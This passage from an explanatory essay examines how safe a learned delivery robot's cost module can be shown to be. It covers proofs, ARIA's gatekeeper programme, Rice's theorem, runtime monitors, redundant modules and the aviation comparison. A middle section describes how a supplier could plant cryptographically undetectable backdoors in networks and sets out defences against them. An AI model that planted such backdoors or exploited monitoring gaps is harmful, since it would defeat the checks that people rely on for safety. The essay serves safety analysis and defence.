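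Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection in their definition, which requires the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more possibilities than will actually occur. If engineers prove the robot safe for every r of at least 0.5, the proof holds on ice and on dry ground. But the robot must then travel more slowly, at no more than 1 metre per second if it has to stop within a metre. Tests also depend on an assumption, that the robot will meet situations like those tested. In a proof, the assumptions are at least written down, so people can challenge them one at a time.

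*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn a world model alongside a simplified, checkable version of it, with a measurable error between the two. Measuring this error is easier than making it small enough. If a model's probabilities may be wrong by ε at each step, the risk over n steps may be wrong by up to nε. To guarantee less than one collision in a million trips of 1,000 steps, ε would have to be below one in a billion. Showing this from observation alone would take about three billion steps without a discrepancy, by the 3/n rule.

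The reply therefore works well for brakes, because physics limits how slippery a pavement can be and engineers can allow for the worst case. It works much less well for people's reactions to a robot. Most robots couldn't move if they had to allow for everything people might do, and a model that allows for less may leave out a reaction that matters.

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice has changed direction. ARIA (2024), a British government research agency, divided its Safeguarded AI programme into three technical areas. The programme, led at first by Dalrymple, aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme cancelled its second area, machine learning, in late 2025 and moved that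 area's £18 million to tools that help AI systems write models and proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

This should make it easier to prove that a cost module's code is correct. It will help less in showing that a robot keeps its true cost low. Ammann notes that when machines do more of the proving, trust depends on the specification and the assumptions, which people still have to check.

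### Two limits from theory

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes cite this result, known as Rice's theorem, as a reason why nobody can verify an AI system. To see why the theorem holds, suppose a program could test whether any given robot controller will ever drive at a person. For any program Q, we could write a controller that stands still while it runs Q, then drives at a person if Q finishes. Testing that controller would show whether Q ever finishes, which Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case.

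The theorem rules out a single test that is always right about all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular controller is safe, and developers can choose to use only controllers that have such a proof. They will then reject some safe controllers because they could not prove them safe. The theorem doesn't apply to a ReLU network of fixed size, because the network always finishes running and there are only finitely many cases to check. The obstacle is the time needed to check them.

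A supplier who wants to deceive the verifier poses a different problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the network, so that anyone with a secret key can get a loan by changing a few unimportant digits in the application. The supplier of the robot's Prosociality Score Model could similarly make it score any scene as good when a faint pattern is present.

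One construction can alter any network and uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. Someone without the key has no efficient way to find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. This guarantee covers only inspectors who send the network inputs and read its outputs, so an inspector who has the weights might find the mechanism. Further training may not remove it.

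Two other constructions are hard to detect even for an inspector who has the weights and the training data. One applies to a method called random Fourier features, the other to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Training starts from random numbers in both cases. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but replaces those numbers with ones that only look random. To detect the difference efficiently, an inspector would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

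Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that if nobody can efficiently tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, no efficient verifier can certify the honest network as robust, even if no small change to its input could fool it. A verifier that could certify it would refuse to certify the backdoored network, and would thereby tell the two apart.

These results do not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident, and the constructions that stay hidden from an inspector who has the weights do not cover a deep network like the one the robot uses for perception. Developers can also defend against a backdoor without detecting it. They can supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the supplier followed the training procedure. They can also add noise to every input, which works if they know how large the attacker's changes may be. A one-line formula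 like 100h + 0.1d is safer still, because anybody can read all of it.

### Checks while the robot is working

Since the assumptions behind a proof can stop holding after release, developers have to keep checking them. They can compare the cost that the robot predicted for each trip with the cost that the module returned for what happened. Some overrun is normal because of the optimiser's curse. A running total can separate a fault from ordinary noise:

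Tₙ = max(0, Tₙ₋₁ + measured cost − predicted cost − k)

Suppose trips normally overrun by 0.1 and developers set the allowance k to 0.3. The total then stays near 0. If a fault raises the average overrun to 0.8, the total grows by about 0.5 per trip and passes an alarm level of 10 after about 20 trips, even if no single trip looks odd.

Developers should pool the logs of each cost term across a fleet so that they notice problems sooner. If 100h normally changes the route on one trip in 1,000, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day should record about ten cases daily. A day with none would be a strong warning, because it would happen by chance less than once in 20,000 days. With a single robot making 20 trips a day, developers would need about five months to get even a weaker warning.

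While the robot is parked, developers can also replay the scenes they use to revalidate the module after updates, such as the sunny bus stop. The robot must keep these replayed scenes out of its training data, or the critic will learn from them as if they were real experience.

Another option is to add a second cost module, built by a different team from the same specification and using different sensors. Suppose each module passes one in 1,000 dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, as Dalrymple and colleagues assume in a similar example, both pass only one in a million. But if a tenth of each module's errors come from a shared cause, such as fog, both pass about one in 10,000.

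The second module gives more protection if it checks only the final plan than if the planner also uses it to score candidates. A planner like the one Tian and colleagues tested scores 9,000 candidate plans before it acts. If all 9,000 were dangerous and the errors were independent from plan to plan, a planner using a single module would almost certainly find a plan that the module wrongly rates as safe. If the planner scored candidates with both modules, it would find one that both wrongly rate as safe about 0.9% of the time. If it used one module for scoring and the other checked only the final plan, a dangerous plan would get through about 0.1% of the time. This advantage depends on the robot stopping when the second module rejects the plan. If the robot plans again after every rejection, it is again searching for a plan that passes both modules.

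The last check can also intervene. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour engineers certify. For the delivery robot, the backup could brake whenever B gets close to 0. The proof then depends only on the brakes, the distance sensor, how people may move and a few lines of code, not on how the learned planner works. Developers should count how often the backup takes over, because it can hide that the planner has stopped avoiding risk. Worse, a world model that has learned that the backup always brakes will predict a low h for reckless routes, and the planner will come to rely on the backup.

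| Check | A silent failure it catches | A silent failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted against measured cost | The world model expects passengers to stand still | Perception encodes a person as a bench, so both costs are too low |
| How often each term matters | After an update, the risk term looks up the wrong name and is always 0 | The risk term responds to bright light about as often as it should respond to people |
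| Known test scenes | Retraining has changed what the first latent number represents | A parcel covers the camera, which the recorded scenes bypass |
| Second cost module | One of the two programs measures distance in centimetres | Neither team's training data included wheelchairs |
| Verified backup controller | The fast policy drives at people queueing along a wall | The distance sensor fails to detect a small child |

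### Does the comparison with aircraft hold?

LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe the same way they made jetliners safe. He told TIME that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. Reliable design also depends on certain conditions, only some of which hold for a learned agent.

American and European regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Nobody can show this by flying, because the three billion hours needed without such a failure would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails, list the combinations that would be catastrophic, and multiply the rates of parts that fail independently. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent ones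 fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. To keep failures independent, manufacturers separate power supplies and wiring, and some use different processors and software from different teams. Software doesn't wear out, so instead of relying on a failure rate for it, regulators require manufacturers to trace every requirement to code and tests.

The robot's brakes, battery and cost formula fit this scheme well, but its perception fits badly because the rate at which it misses people depends on the light, weather and street. A rate measured in summer may be wrong in winter. Two perception networks trained on the same recordings may also fail at the same time, though a camera and a laser sensor are less likely to.

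Aircraft also stay as the regulator approved them, and pilots keep them within stated limits of speed, height and weather. A frozen cost module stays as approved, but a world model or critic that keeps learning does not. A delivery robot can have operating limits too, such as staying on mapped streets and keeping off ice. Such limits are hard to identify for the general-purpose assistant that LeCun wants to build.

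A planner favours plans whose cost the model underestimates, so in effect it searches for cases where the model is wrong. Failure rates that developers measure on ordinary scenes are therefore too low for the scenes the planner chooses, and multiplying those rates together makes the error worse. An ordinary jet engine doesn't have this problem, because none of its parts search for the loads at which the engineers' calculations are wrong.

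LeCun's "iterative refinement" also depends on noticing what went wrong. After an air crash, investigators spend months studying the wreckage and flight recorder, but when a robot's risk term has been 0 since its last update, its log looks normal until it hits somebody. Monitoring can catch such failures earlier, but only if some measurement would reveal them.

The comparison with aviation is strongest for aviation's own neural networks. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and replace a lookup table that engineers had already worked out. When a network differed from the table, Reluplex could find an input that showed the difference, and the engineers could retrain the network. A cost module that takes distance, speed and braking force as inputs could come close to this standard, but one that scores "joy in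 nearby humans" could not, because nobody has a table of right answers to check it against.
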